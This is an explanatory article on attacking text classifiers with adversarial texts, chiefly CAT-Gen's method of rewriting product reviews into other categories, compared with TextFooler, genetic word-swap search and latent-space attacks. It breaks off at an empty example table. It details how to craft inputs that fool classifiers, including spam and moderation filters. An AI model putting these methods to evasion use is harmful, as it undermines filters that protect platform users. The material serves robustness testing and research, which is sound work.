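# Controlled adversarial text generation: attacking text classifiers by changing attributes that do not affect the label

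## What are an adversarial text and a label-irrelevant attribute?

Controlled adversarial text generation is a method for finding texts that a text classifier gets wrong. A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. The method takes a text that the classifier labels correctly, rewrites it to change one property that should not affect the label, and runs the classifier again. For example, if a sentiment classifier labels praise for a kitchen knife as positive but the same praise for a phone as negative, its label depends partly on the product.

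The running example is a sentiment classifier that labels product reviews "positive" or "negative". Developers build such classifiers in two main ways. They can take an encoder, a fairly small neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and train it further on labelled reviews so that its last layer gives a probability for each label. Or they can prompt a large language model with the review and the list of labels, and take the label from its reply. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two approaches on four standard datasets. The encoders did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency.

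Companies run such classifiers at scale. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system at the retailer Wayfair. A prompted language model picks out up to five aspects of each review, such as comfort or assembly, and marks each one positive, mixed or negative. Platforms also use classifiers to filter content. Amazon uses language models and other signals, such as review history, to look for fake reviews, and it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fakes in 2025, according to its *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience*. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which online platforms must report their moderation decisions, listed 3.8 billion decisions for the six months to early September 2026. Platforms made 43% of these decisions without a human, though the count covers all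 kinds of content, not only text.

### The attack, formally

Let x be a text, y its true label (the answer a careful human reader would give) and f(x) the label assigned by the target classifier, the one under attack. An adversarial text x′ is made from x and still has the true label y, but f(x′) ≠ y. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for such attacks, a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless".

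That attack swapped one word. Controlled adversarial text generation changes an attribute, meaning a property of the text as a whole, such as the product category of a review, its style or its tone. Each setting of the attribute ("knives", "phones") is an attribute value. Given a text x with true label y and attribute value a, the attacker looks for a text x′ such that:

1. x′ has a different attribute value, a′ ≠ a;
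2. the true label of x′ is still y;
3. f(x′) ≠ y.

A program can check the classifier's error by running f on x′ and comparing two labels. Only people can supply the true label, but most studies assume it. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the method under this name, writes the attack as (x, y) → (x′, y), with the same y on both sides, and assumes that the attribute does not affect the label. The notation in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that alter individual words or characters, also gives the adversarial text the original's label. The TextAttack library constrains x′ with, for example, a grammar check or a minimum similarity between sentence encodings, but these are substitutes for a reader's judgement.

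Definitions of success also differ slightly. Wang and colleagues require the classifier's answer to change, f(x′) ≠ f(x). This is equivalent to an error when the classifier labels x correctly, but if it labels x incorrectly, the new answer may be correct.

An attribute is label-irrelevant if it can change without changing the true label. Which attributes qualify depends on the task. Product category is irrelevant to sentiment, but it is the label for a program that sorts reviews into departments. Even when an attribute is generally irrelevant, changing it can still change the label of a particular text. For example, "razor-sharp edges" is praise in a knife review but becomes a complaint if the product is changed to a phone.

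A label-irrelevant attribute may still correlate with the label in the training data, which is probably a large part of why the attack works. In the Wayfair data, 99% of customers' remarks about aesthetics are positive, but only 76% of those about assembly are. A classifier trained on such reviews can reduce its average error by treating the word "assembly" as a mild sign of discontent, which a careful reader would not do when a review praises the assembly.

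### Controlled generation

To produce x′, the attacker needs a generator that can follow an instruction to change the attribute value and otherwise keep the text. Generating text under such an instruction is called controlled generation, and the output is called a rewrite of the original. In the early systems, an encoder turns the original into a numerical code for its content, and a decoder turns that code, together with a second code for the wanted attribute value, back into words. A training signal penalises the decoder whenever its output lacks the wanted value.

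Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, took this signal from a discriminator, a classifier that recognises the attribute. They trained their generator to minimise a sum of three losses:

total loss = reconstruction loss + λ₁ × attribute loss + λ₂ × content loss

The reconstruction loss measures how badly the generator reproduces real sentences from their codes, and includes a term that keeps the content codes close to a standard distribution. The attribute loss is high when the discriminator does not detect the intended attribute value in the output. The content loss is high when the encoder does not recover the original content code from the output. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the losses, and Hu and colleagues used 0.1 for both.

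Unlike images, text is made of discrete words, so a small change to the generator does not produce a small change in the sentence, and the discriminator's output gives no gradient (direction of improvement) to train on. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the discriminator the generator's probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of the chosen words.

The content loss keeps other properties from changing along with the sentiment. With this loss and a fixed content code, the model generated "the film is strictly routine!" when the sentiment code was negative and "the film is full of imagination." when it was positive. Without the loss, one such pair was "the acting is bad" and "the movie is so much fun", where the subject also changed. Even with the loss, Hu and colleagues occasionally saw irrelevant attributes change, and they worked only with sentences of up to 15 words.

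Pairs of texts with the same content but different attribute values are rare, so it is useful that a model can be trained without them. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) uses two unmatched collections of sentences from restaurant reviews, one negative and one positive. An encoder maps a sentence to a code meant to be free of style, and a decoder turns that code into a sentence in the other style. Discriminators are used to train the model so that its converted sentences, as a population, are indistinguishable from real sentences in the target style. A sentiment classifier found the target sentiment in 78.4% of the converted sentences. Human judges, who also required the content to be preserved, accepted 41.5%, so an automatic check on the attribute is evidently weak evidence about the rest of the sentence.

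Both teams changed the sentiment and tried to keep everything else. An attack on a sentiment classifier has to change the product category and keep the sentiment. The product category therefore goes into the attribute code and the sentiment has to stay in the content code, but no term of the loss above specifically preserves it there.

Style transfer has since become much simpler to use. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) traces the field from these encoder–decoder systems to large language models that rewrite a text on request, with a few examples or none. A sentence or two of instructions then replaces the separate encoder, decoder and discriminator.

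### The attacker's access and purpose

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target classifier. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and collect outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A white-box attacker can compute gradients and use them to work out how to change an input to raise the classifier's error.

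Some black-box attackers receive the classifier's confidence scores, and others receive only the final label. If a rewrite lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.61, an attacker with scores can see that this attribute value is promising, while one with only labels sees "positive" both times. Encoders that a company runs itself provide such probabilities, but Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial language-model services typically return a bare answer or a score that is hard to compare across versions. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) therefore assumes an attacker who has only final labels and 50 sample texts. The target in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) is a language model that classifies from a prompt with no task-specific training.

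In principle, an attacker can use attribute changes with little access to the target classifier. A separate generator produces the rewrites, and the attacker only has to run the target classifier on each one. An attacker who cannot run it can train a substitute classifier, find adversarial texts for the substitute and hope that they also work on the target.

People use the method for two purposes, evasion and testing, which place different demands on the text. In evasion, someone tries to get a text past a filter, as researchers demonstrated with spam filters as early as 2004. The text must still have its intended effect on human readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) point out in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that hate speech fails if nobody perceives it as hateful, and a phishing email fails if its English is strange. The evader also has a narrow choice of attributes to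 change. A spammer who sells pills can change the tone of the advertisement, but has no use for a version that sells books.

In testing, developers attack their own classifier to find its faults before someone else does. They usually have white-box access, and NIST says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to study worst-case adversaries. Developers can change any label-irrelevant attribute, and a slightly clumsy rewrite may still be informative, but the rewrite must keep the true label. If the phone review has turned into a complaint, the classifier was right to call it negative, and the tester has recorded a fault that does not exist. If the developer then uses adversarial training, which adds adversarial texts to the training data with their assumed labels, the classifier will be trained on a wrong label.

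### Measures

*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds a text that the classifier gets wrong, judged by the original input's label. If an attacker attacks 200 reviews and finds such a text for 150, the rate is 75%.

*Validity* is the share of adversarial texts that still have the original text's true label, as judged by people. Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 people assess texts from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts and to only 88.78% of untouched texts, so a fair benchmark for validity is somewhat below 100%. Multiplying the success rate by validity gives the share of inputs for which the attacker has found a genuine failure. If 72% of the 150 texts above are valid, that share is 108 of the 200 reviews, or 54%.

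*Perplexity* is a rough measure of fluency based on how well a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a text in which the model gives every word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Lower scores indicate more fluent text, but only scores from the same language model are comparable. Wang and colleagues scored one set of adversarial texts with three models and got 729.5, 868.7 and 358.9.

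*BLEU-4* measures overlap in wording, from 0 to 100. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the rewrite's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the original, with a penalty if the rewrite is shorter than the original. If "knife" is changed to "phone" in "this knife is very light and handy", the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, which gives a BLEU-4 of 64. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that in style transfer, high overlap with the input counts as preserved content, whereas Wang and colleagues count low overlap as diversity.

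Adversarial texts *transfer* when they fool a classifier other than the one they were made for. If 1,000 texts all fool one classifier and a second classifier labels 600 of them correctly, 40% transfer. Papers often report the second classifier's accuracy instead, here 60%, so a lower number means more transfer.

The last two measures describe the classifier itself. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reviews the classifier labels negative that are negative) and recall (the share of negative reviews that it labels negative). Precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, an F1 of 0.9 for the positive label and 0.5 for the negative label give a macro F1 of 0.7.

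*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher "positive" score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive reviews score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative reviews score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive review scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends on how the classifier's scores rank the reviews, it is of little use when only the final labels are available.

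## How does changing an attribute differ from swapping words?

A word-substitution attack replaces single words with near-synonyms, such as "Perfect" with "Spotless", until the classifier mislabels the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as the most common kind of attack in the literature, so it is the natural benchmark for attribute changes. Two well-known examples, TextFooler and a genetic search, differ in how they choose words.

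### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs the target classifier's confidence scores. It has four steps:

1. Rank the words by importance. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and runs the classifier on what is left. If F(X) is the classifier's score for the correct label on the text X, the importance of a word w is F(X) − F(X without w). If the deletion also flips the classifier's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of the new label. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.
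2. Collect candidates for the most important word. TextFooler uses an embedding space, in which each word is a vector and words with similar meanings should lie close together. It takes up to 50 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.
3. Filter the candidates. TextFooler keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word. It puts each one into the sentence and discards it if a sentence encoder rates the new sentence as too different from the original.
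4. Make the swap. If any remaining candidates fool the classifier, TextFooler uses the one that gives the most similar sentence, and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

For example, suppose a classifier gives "this knife is very light and handy" a positive score of 0.95. Removing "handy" lowers the score to 0.70, and removing "light" lowers it to 0.85, so their importances are 0.25 and 0.10, and TextFooler starts with "handy". If replacing "handy" with "convenient" lowers the score to 0.60, TextFooler keeps that swap and tries replacing "light" next.

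Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a widely used encoder. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On longer film reviews from the IMDB website, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only 6.1% of the words. TextFooler ran the classifier 166 times per short review (20 words on average) and 1,134 times per long one (215 words). When Jin and colleagues skipped the ranking step and picked words at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

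### A genetic search

TextFooler is greedy, meaning it never undoes a swap. The earlier *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many variants of a text and combines the best of them.

The algorithm's basic step changes one word. It picks a word at random, favouring words that have many close neighbours, and finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, then inserts the one that gives the highest score to the attacker's chosen wrong label.

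The search starts by applying this move to the original 60 times separately, to produce 60 variants. If the best variant fools the classifier, the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm keeps that variant and replaces the rest with 59 children. For each child, it draws two parents, favouring variants with a high score for the wrong label. It takes each word from one of the two parents at random, then applies the move once more. If one parent contains "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other "terrible acting, horrific plot", a child can inherit both changes. Alzantot and colleagues limited the search to 20 generations and to changing at most 20% of the words in a film review.

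The genetic search succeeded on 97% of film reviews against an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic move greedily succeeded on only 52%. In one review, the search replaced each "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier went from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% confidence in "positive", although the review was still just as negative.

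### Failed swaps

Wang and colleagues print several bad word swaps from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. TextFooler changed "relaxing on his day off" to "relaxing on his nowadays off", and "The two men are friends" to "The three men are dudes". The genetic search changed "some air" to "some airplane" in a sentence about a skier, and "talking to his wife" to "chitchat to his girl".

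These errors have different causes. "Nowadays" is related to "day" but does not fit the grammar. "Air" has several senses, and "airplane" is related to the wrong one. "Two" and "three" probably lie close together in the embedding space because they occur in similar contexts, but changing the number can change the true label in this task. Jin and colleagues report a similar case, in which "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not. Wang and colleagues chose their examples to motivate their own method, so we can't tell from them how often such errors happen.

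Swapping one word at a time also cannot produce some texts. Suppose an attacker wants to turn "the blade stays sharp" into "the battery lasts all day". Both are praise, but the intermediate sentences, such as "the battery stays sharp", make little sense, and a similarity filter should reject them. A generator that rewrites the whole sentence for a new product can change all the words that depend on the product at once.

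### Moving a sentence's hidden representation

Other attacks also generate whole sentences, but without choosing an attribute value. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched among the numerical codes that a generator turns into sentences. They trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the critic, learns to tell generated data from real data and the generator learns to fool it. They also trained an inverter, which maps an existing sentence x to its code I(x), a vector of 100 numbers. Writing G for the generator and f for the target classifier, the adversarial text is G(z\*), where z\* is the code closest to I(x) that changes the classifier's answer:

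z\* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

To find a code whose sentence changes the classifier's answer, the simpler of the two algorithms samples 100 codes very close to I(x), turns each into a sentence and runs the classifier on it. If no answer changes, the algorithm samples 100 more from a ring slightly farther out, and repeats this until one does. The attack works on a black-box classifier because it needs only the final labels.

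A short distance between codes does not guarantee a similar meaning. Small changes to the code for "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" produced sentences about an acoustic guitar, an accordion and "playing with an elephant". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the implicit assumption that a small enough change leaves a text in the same class.

This assumption is weakest against good classifiers, because the search has to go further to fool them. The average move was 0.12 for a classifier with 62% accuracy and 0.26 for one with 89% accuracy. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, readers judged 81% of the sentences that fooled a mid-range classifier to be similar to the originals, but only 58% of those that fooled the best one. One attack on the best classifier started with a sentence about a man who "walks among the large trees" and the claim that he "is lost in the woods", which may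 or may not be true. The search changed the claim to "lost in a bed", and the classifier changed its answer to "contradiction", which most readers would probably say was correct.

### Generating texts from scratch

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, generated adversarial texts without starting from an original text. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that turns a random code and a chosen label into a text. For example, the attacker asks for a negative film review and hopes that people will read it as negative while the classifier labels it positive.

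The generator is trained with three kinds of loss. A reconstruction loss trains it to write film reviews. An adversarial loss is low when the target classifier gives the wrong label, and computing it requires white-box access. The third loss comes from a discriminator for each label, which learns to tell generated reviews from real reviews with that label, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. After training, the attacker can generate any number of texts without running the target classifier. When Ren and colleagues used the model to transform existing reviews, it took 0.014 seconds per text.

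The discriminators were essential for keeping the generated texts valid. Without them, the attack success rate on short film reviews was 94.1%, but validity was only 15%, based on a manual check of 100 texts. With them, the success rate was 90.2% and validity was 75%. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to make a classifier call a "positive" review negative is to add words like "bad", which also makes the review negative to human readers. An attack optimised only to cause classifier errors will tend to add such words.

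This is also controlled generation, but it controls the label and lets everything else vary, whereas an attribute attack must keep the original text's label.

### How large are the search spaces?

If a 25-word review has ten replaceable words with five synonyms each, swapping words gives 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions, including the original, because each of the ten words can stay the same or become one of its five synonyms. But every version keeps the other 15 words in the same positions. If the attacker may change at most 20% of the words, as in the genetic search, 934,925 altered versions remain.

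If the attribute is product category and there are ten categories, the attacker can try nine rewrites. Each can differ from the original in most of its content words. Wang and colleagues measured less overlap with the original for their rewrites than for word swaps.

These counts are a poor guide to how many classifier runs an attack needs or how strong it is, because no attack tries 60 million versions. In this example, TextFooler would run the classifier at most 76 times: once on the original, 25 times with a word deleted and 50 times with a candidate inserted. The attribute attack would run it ten times, though a generator can write several rewrites for each category, so there could be more than nine rewrites. The more important difference is probably the kind of fault each attack can find. Word swaps test the classifier on many texts very close to the original, while rewrites test it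 on a few texts with different vocabulary.

The attacks also rely on different assumptions about the label:

| Attack | What changes | What stays fixed | Why the label should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution (Jin and colleagues; Alzantot and colleagues) | Some single words | All other words, and the word order | The new words are synonyms |
| Hidden representation (Zhao and colleagues) | The sentence's code, and so possibly any word | Nothing in particular, but the new code stays near the old one | Nearby codes should give similar sentences |
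| Generation from scratch (Ren and colleagues) | Everything, as there is no original | The label that the attacker asks for | The text resembles real texts with that label |
| Attribute change (Wang and colleagues) | The attribute value and the words that depend on it | The rest of the content, if the generator works well | The attribute has no bearing on the label |

An attribute attack requires that the attribute be irrelevant to the label and that the generator not change anything else that affects the label. If the generator drops a "not" while changing a knife into a phone, the correct label can change even though the product category is irrelevant to it. A word-substitution attack leaves most of the text unchanged, which gives some protection against a bad swap.

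### Are the substitutes really synonyms?

Early checks suggested that word substitution usually preserves the label. Jin and colleagues had human judges label original and adversarial film reviews, and the labels agreed for 92% of 100 sentences. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of the answers from 20 volunteers matched the original sentiment.

In a later study, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether word swaps preserved the meaning of a text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic search, both well below 4 ("agree"). TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", for example. This changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative, but a human reader might also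 judge the new text to be negative.

Grammar also suffered, with an automatic checker finding more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic search. Some of this may come from word swapping in general, since *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that substitutions made by people also increased the number of errors in 34.7% of texts.

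Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and by adding the grammar checker. For short film reviews, the average meaning score rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. For Yelp reviews, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. The word threshold had the largest effect. When they removed it and kept the other two constraints, success on the short film reviews rose to 52.9%. Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on words that were only loosely related to the originals. The strict thresholds presumably also reject some harmless swaps, so the share of reviews with a valid adversarial version is probably higher than 10.6%.

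Under TextFooler's original constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. The genetic search ran the classifier about 3,200 times per text, compared with 77 for the greedy search. Relaxing the constraints raised the success rate far more than improving the search did.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) first examined the substitutes used in PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Of 26,600 swaps, only 20.2% used a synonym for the word's sense in the sentence, and 75.4% used a synonym for some other sense. For example, WordNet lists "commend" for "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for it. Only "commend" works in "I highly recommend it".

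Of 30 candidates per word from the embedding space that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense and about 27 had no such relation to the original word in WordNet. These figures are not validity rates, because a program decided which sense each word had and WordNet does not list every acceptable substitute. The texts were also news articles that the classifier sorts by topic, and a sports report with a few odd words is still clearly about sport.

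TextFooler did fairly well in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Readers gave 85.9% of its texts the original sentiment label, which was not significantly below the share for untouched texts. A faster version of the genetic search got 84.2%. This may be because sentiment is a coarse label and several words in a review usually indicate it, so it can survive some bad swaps. Readers were less impressed with the meaning of TextFooler's texts, which they rated 2.47 out of 4. They suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of them, compared with 21.43% of the untouched texts.

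Two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, had a validity of only 55.4%, close to the 50% that guessing between two labels would give. Both take their substitutes from a language model that predicts which words fit a given position. Words that fit the same position can have opposite meanings, such as "delicious" and "awful" in "the food was ...". The survey's average over all nine attacks therefore doesn't show the large difference between methods.

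### Do rewrites fool classifiers more often?

Preserving meaning better does not make an attack more successful, and there is evidence that it makes an attack less successful. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five Bangla sentiment classifiers on four datasets. They compared BAE and TextFooler with two attacks that rewrite the whole sentence, one using a paraphrasing model and the other translating the sentence into English and back. They also tried a word-swap attack of their own.

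BAE had the highest attack success rate, 54.2%, followed by TextFooler with 32.1%. Translating back and forth succeeded on 21.5% of texts and paraphrasing on 15.3%. Ahmed and colleagues' own word-swap attack succeeded on 0.2%, so swapping words does not guarantee success. They say BAE and TextFooler lead because they can change the text word by word until the label flips. The paraphraser has to produce a fluent sentence with the same meaning and gets one attempt per text.

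All of these rates are for classifiers that had already gone through one of three versions of adversarial training. Every version included rewrites but only one also included word swaps, which could have biased the comparison against the rewrites. But the order was the same in the version that included both, with 51.7% for BAE and 14.1% for paraphrasing.

A larger problem is that nobody checked the labels of the altered texts. Ahmed and colleagues relied on an automatic similarity threshold, and they note that one of their successful paraphrases changed the meaning. If BAE and TextFooler produced valid examples as often in Bangla as Dyrmishi and colleagues found in English, their rates of genuine failures would be about 30% and 28%. This estimate is rough because it applies validity rates from one language and set of data to another, but it removes most of BAE's lead over TextFooler and leaves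 both ahead of the rewrites.

The rewrites in this benchmark were ordinary paraphrases, not aimed at changing the product, style or sentence structure. They test whether a classifier can handle the same content in new wording. An attribute attack also moves the text into a category or style where the classifier may have learned misleading associations, and it can try several attribute values. For both reasons, its success rate could well be higher than that of a single paraphrase.

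## How does CAT-Gen attack a sentiment classifier by changing the product category?

Wang and colleagues built CAT-Gen (Controlled Adversarial Text Generation), which rewrites a product review for each of nine other product categories and keeps the rewrite on which the sentiment classifier does worst. The attacker has to name the attribute to change in advance. Wang and colleagues leave finding attributes automatically to future work.

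The attack involves five neural networks:

- The *encoder* turns the review into a code z, which should hold its content.
- The *projector* turns the category a into a second code c, a list of 256 numbers.
- The *decoder* writes a sentence from z and c.
- The *category classifier* estimates which category a sentence belongs to.
- The *target classifier* labels the sentence positive or negative.

The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Both classifiers are WordCNNs, small convolutional networks that detect short, informative sequences of words. These were modest models even in 2020, since Jin and colleagues had already attacked the stronger BERT. The results describe an older generation of classifiers and can't be taken as estimates for the encoders and prompted language models in use today.

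The reviews come from Amazon and cover ten categories, including electronics, kitchen goods, games and books. Wang and colleagues dropped every review longer than 25 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They trained the target classifier on 80,000 positive and 80,000 negative reviews, and it labelled 91.9% of the test reviews correctly. They trained the category classifier on 60,000 reviews per category, balanced by sentiment.

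The balance matters because the category classifier later guides the decoder. If 90% of the book reviews were positive but only half of the phone reviews were, the classifier would learn that "wonderful" is weak evidence of a book, and a decoder generating a book review could lower its loss by adding praise. With balanced data, praise in general no longer indicates a category, but particular kinds of praise and complaint still do. "Soft" and "too thin" both suggest clothing, so a decoder generating a clothing review may lower its loss about as much with either one.

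### Learning to copy a review

Wang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder to reproduce a review, given its own category. Writing sₜ for the word at position t, the loss is:

copying loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁; c, z)

Here p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct next word, based on the correct words before it and the two codes. If the review is "this knife is handy" and the decoder gives the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is −log(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.13, using natural logarithms, and "knife" accounts for 0.69 of it. During this training the decoder always continues from the real review and not from its own output (teacher forcing), so an early mistake doesn't affect the predictions that follow.

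The decoder could learn to copy the input perfectly while ignoring the category code c, because z may already encode the word "knife". Changing c would then not change the output. Wang and colleagues ran into a problem of this sort, described below.

CAT-Gen trains the category classifier separately at this stage. This training requires reviews labeled by category, but not pairs of reviews that say the same thing about two different products.

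### Producing another category

The next step is to replace the category code c with the code c′ for a different category, such as phones, and train the decoder to write a sentence that fits it. The loss is:

attribute loss = −E[log q(c′ | D_τ(c′, z))]

D_τ(c′, z) is the decoder's output for the new category, in a softened form that the next subsection explains. The function q is the probability that the category classifier gives to the requested category, and E is the average over categories and sentence codes. If the category classifier gives "phone" a probability of 0.3, the loss for that sentence is 1.20, and it falls to 0.11 if the decoder changes enough words to raise the probability to 0.9.

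Wang and colleagues freeze the category classifier during this step, so the attribute loss updates only the decoder. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the classifier assign the desired category more readily, without improving the text.

The attribute loss has the same form as the one Hu and colleagues used for sentiment, but CAT-Gen has no counterpart to their content loss. Its overview diagram shows the copying loss alongside the attribute loss, to keep the meaning similar, but the copying loss only trains the decoder to reproduce a review under its own category. No loss directly penalizes a change in sentiment when a positive knife review is turned into a phone review. Preserving the sentiment depends on z carrying it and on the balanced category data, which make the decoder less likely to change it.

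### Getting a gradient through discrete words

CAT-Gen faces the same obstacle as the system of Hu and colleagues. Choosing discrete words gives the decoder no gradient to learn from. If "book" has a probability of 0.50 and "phone" 0.30, raising "phone" to 0.31 still leaves "book" as the most probable word, so the sentence and the loss stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero except where one word overtakes another and the output jumps.

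Wang and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax, a technique that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for neural networks that have to make discrete choices. It builds on a known method for drawing a random word. For each word i with probability πᵢ, the method draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). It then picks the word with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. It picks each word with exactly the probability πᵢ.

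Picking the largest sum still blocks the gradient, so Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a set of weights:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The weights add up to 1 and change smoothly with the probabilities. The number τ, the temperature, controls how evenly they spread over the vocabulary. For example, take a vocabulary of three words with probabilities of 0.5 for "book", 0.3 for "phone" and 0.2 for "pan", and suppose the random numbers g are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. "Phone" has the largest sum, and the weights are:

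| Temperature τ | book | phone | pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The category classifier normally reads each word as a vector, but during this training it receives a "soft embedding", the weighted average of all the word vectors. At a temperature of 0.1, that average is 98% "phone" and 2% "book". A small rise in the probability of "phone" slightly changes the average and therefore the category classifier's output, so the gradient can pass back to the decoder.

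A high temperature gives steady gradients, but the category classifier then receives blends that match no real word. Near zero, the blends are almost real words, but the gradients vary a lot between random draws. Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. Low temperatures matter for an attack because the final text must consist of real words. A decoder could produce blends that the category classifier classifies as a phone review, but still write a poor phone review when it has to choose one word at a time.

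Hu and colleagues also used a falling temperature, but without the random numbers g. Another option is to sample real words and reinforce the choices that lead to a low loss. Jang and colleagues explain that this approach gives very noisy gradients, and that the noise grows with the number of alternatives. Gumbel-softmax did better in their experiments, which used images of handwritten digits, not text.

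Wang and colleagues report that Gumbel-softmax also sometimes made training unstable, and that the output sometimes repeated the input sentence. They tuned the temperature carefully, kept the projector to a single layer, and applied dropout to the sentence codes at a rate of 0.5, which sets about half the numbers in each code, chosen at random, to zero during training. Dropout probably reduced the copying because the decoder could rely less on z and had to use the category code more.

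### Trying every category

The target classifier comes in only at the end. For a review with category a and label y, CAT-Gen writes a rewrite s for every other category a′, runs the target classifier on each, and chooses the category with the highest loss:

a\* = argmax over a′ ≠ a of [−log p(y | s with category a′)]

Here p is the probability that the target classifier assigns to y, the original review's label. With two labels, the loss is highest when this probability is lowest.

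Suppose a positive kitchen review has three rewrites, with these invented probabilities:

| Rewrite | P(positive) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Book | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Clothing | 0.35 | 1.05 |

CAT-Gen chooses the clothing rewrite. The attack succeeds because the rewrite's score of 0.35 is below one half, so the target classifier labels it negative. If the only categories were phones and books, CAT-Gen would choose the phone rewrite, and the attack would fail.

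This search runs the target classifier nine times per review and doesn't use its gradients, so a black-box attacker who can see the classifier's confidence scores can carry it out.

Other generators learn directly from the target classifier. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder and decoder on Yelp reviews, also with Gumbel-softmax. Their loss is lower when the generated review fools the target classifier and stays close to the original. Like the generator of Ren and colleagues, this one can change the classifier's prediction by turning a positive review into a negative one. CAT-Gen's decoder is trained without the target classifier, so its training doesn't favor such changes.

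However, the search brings back part of the problem, because it favours rewrites that no longer have the original label as well as those that the target classifier gets wrong. If the clothing rewrite accidentally turned the review into a complaint, a good classifier would give "positive" a low probability, and CAT-Gen would choose the rewrite for that reason.

### What do the rewrites look like?

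In one successful attack, Wang and colleagues changed a positive film review into a clothing review:

| Film review (classified as positive) | Clothing review (classified as negative) |
|---|---|
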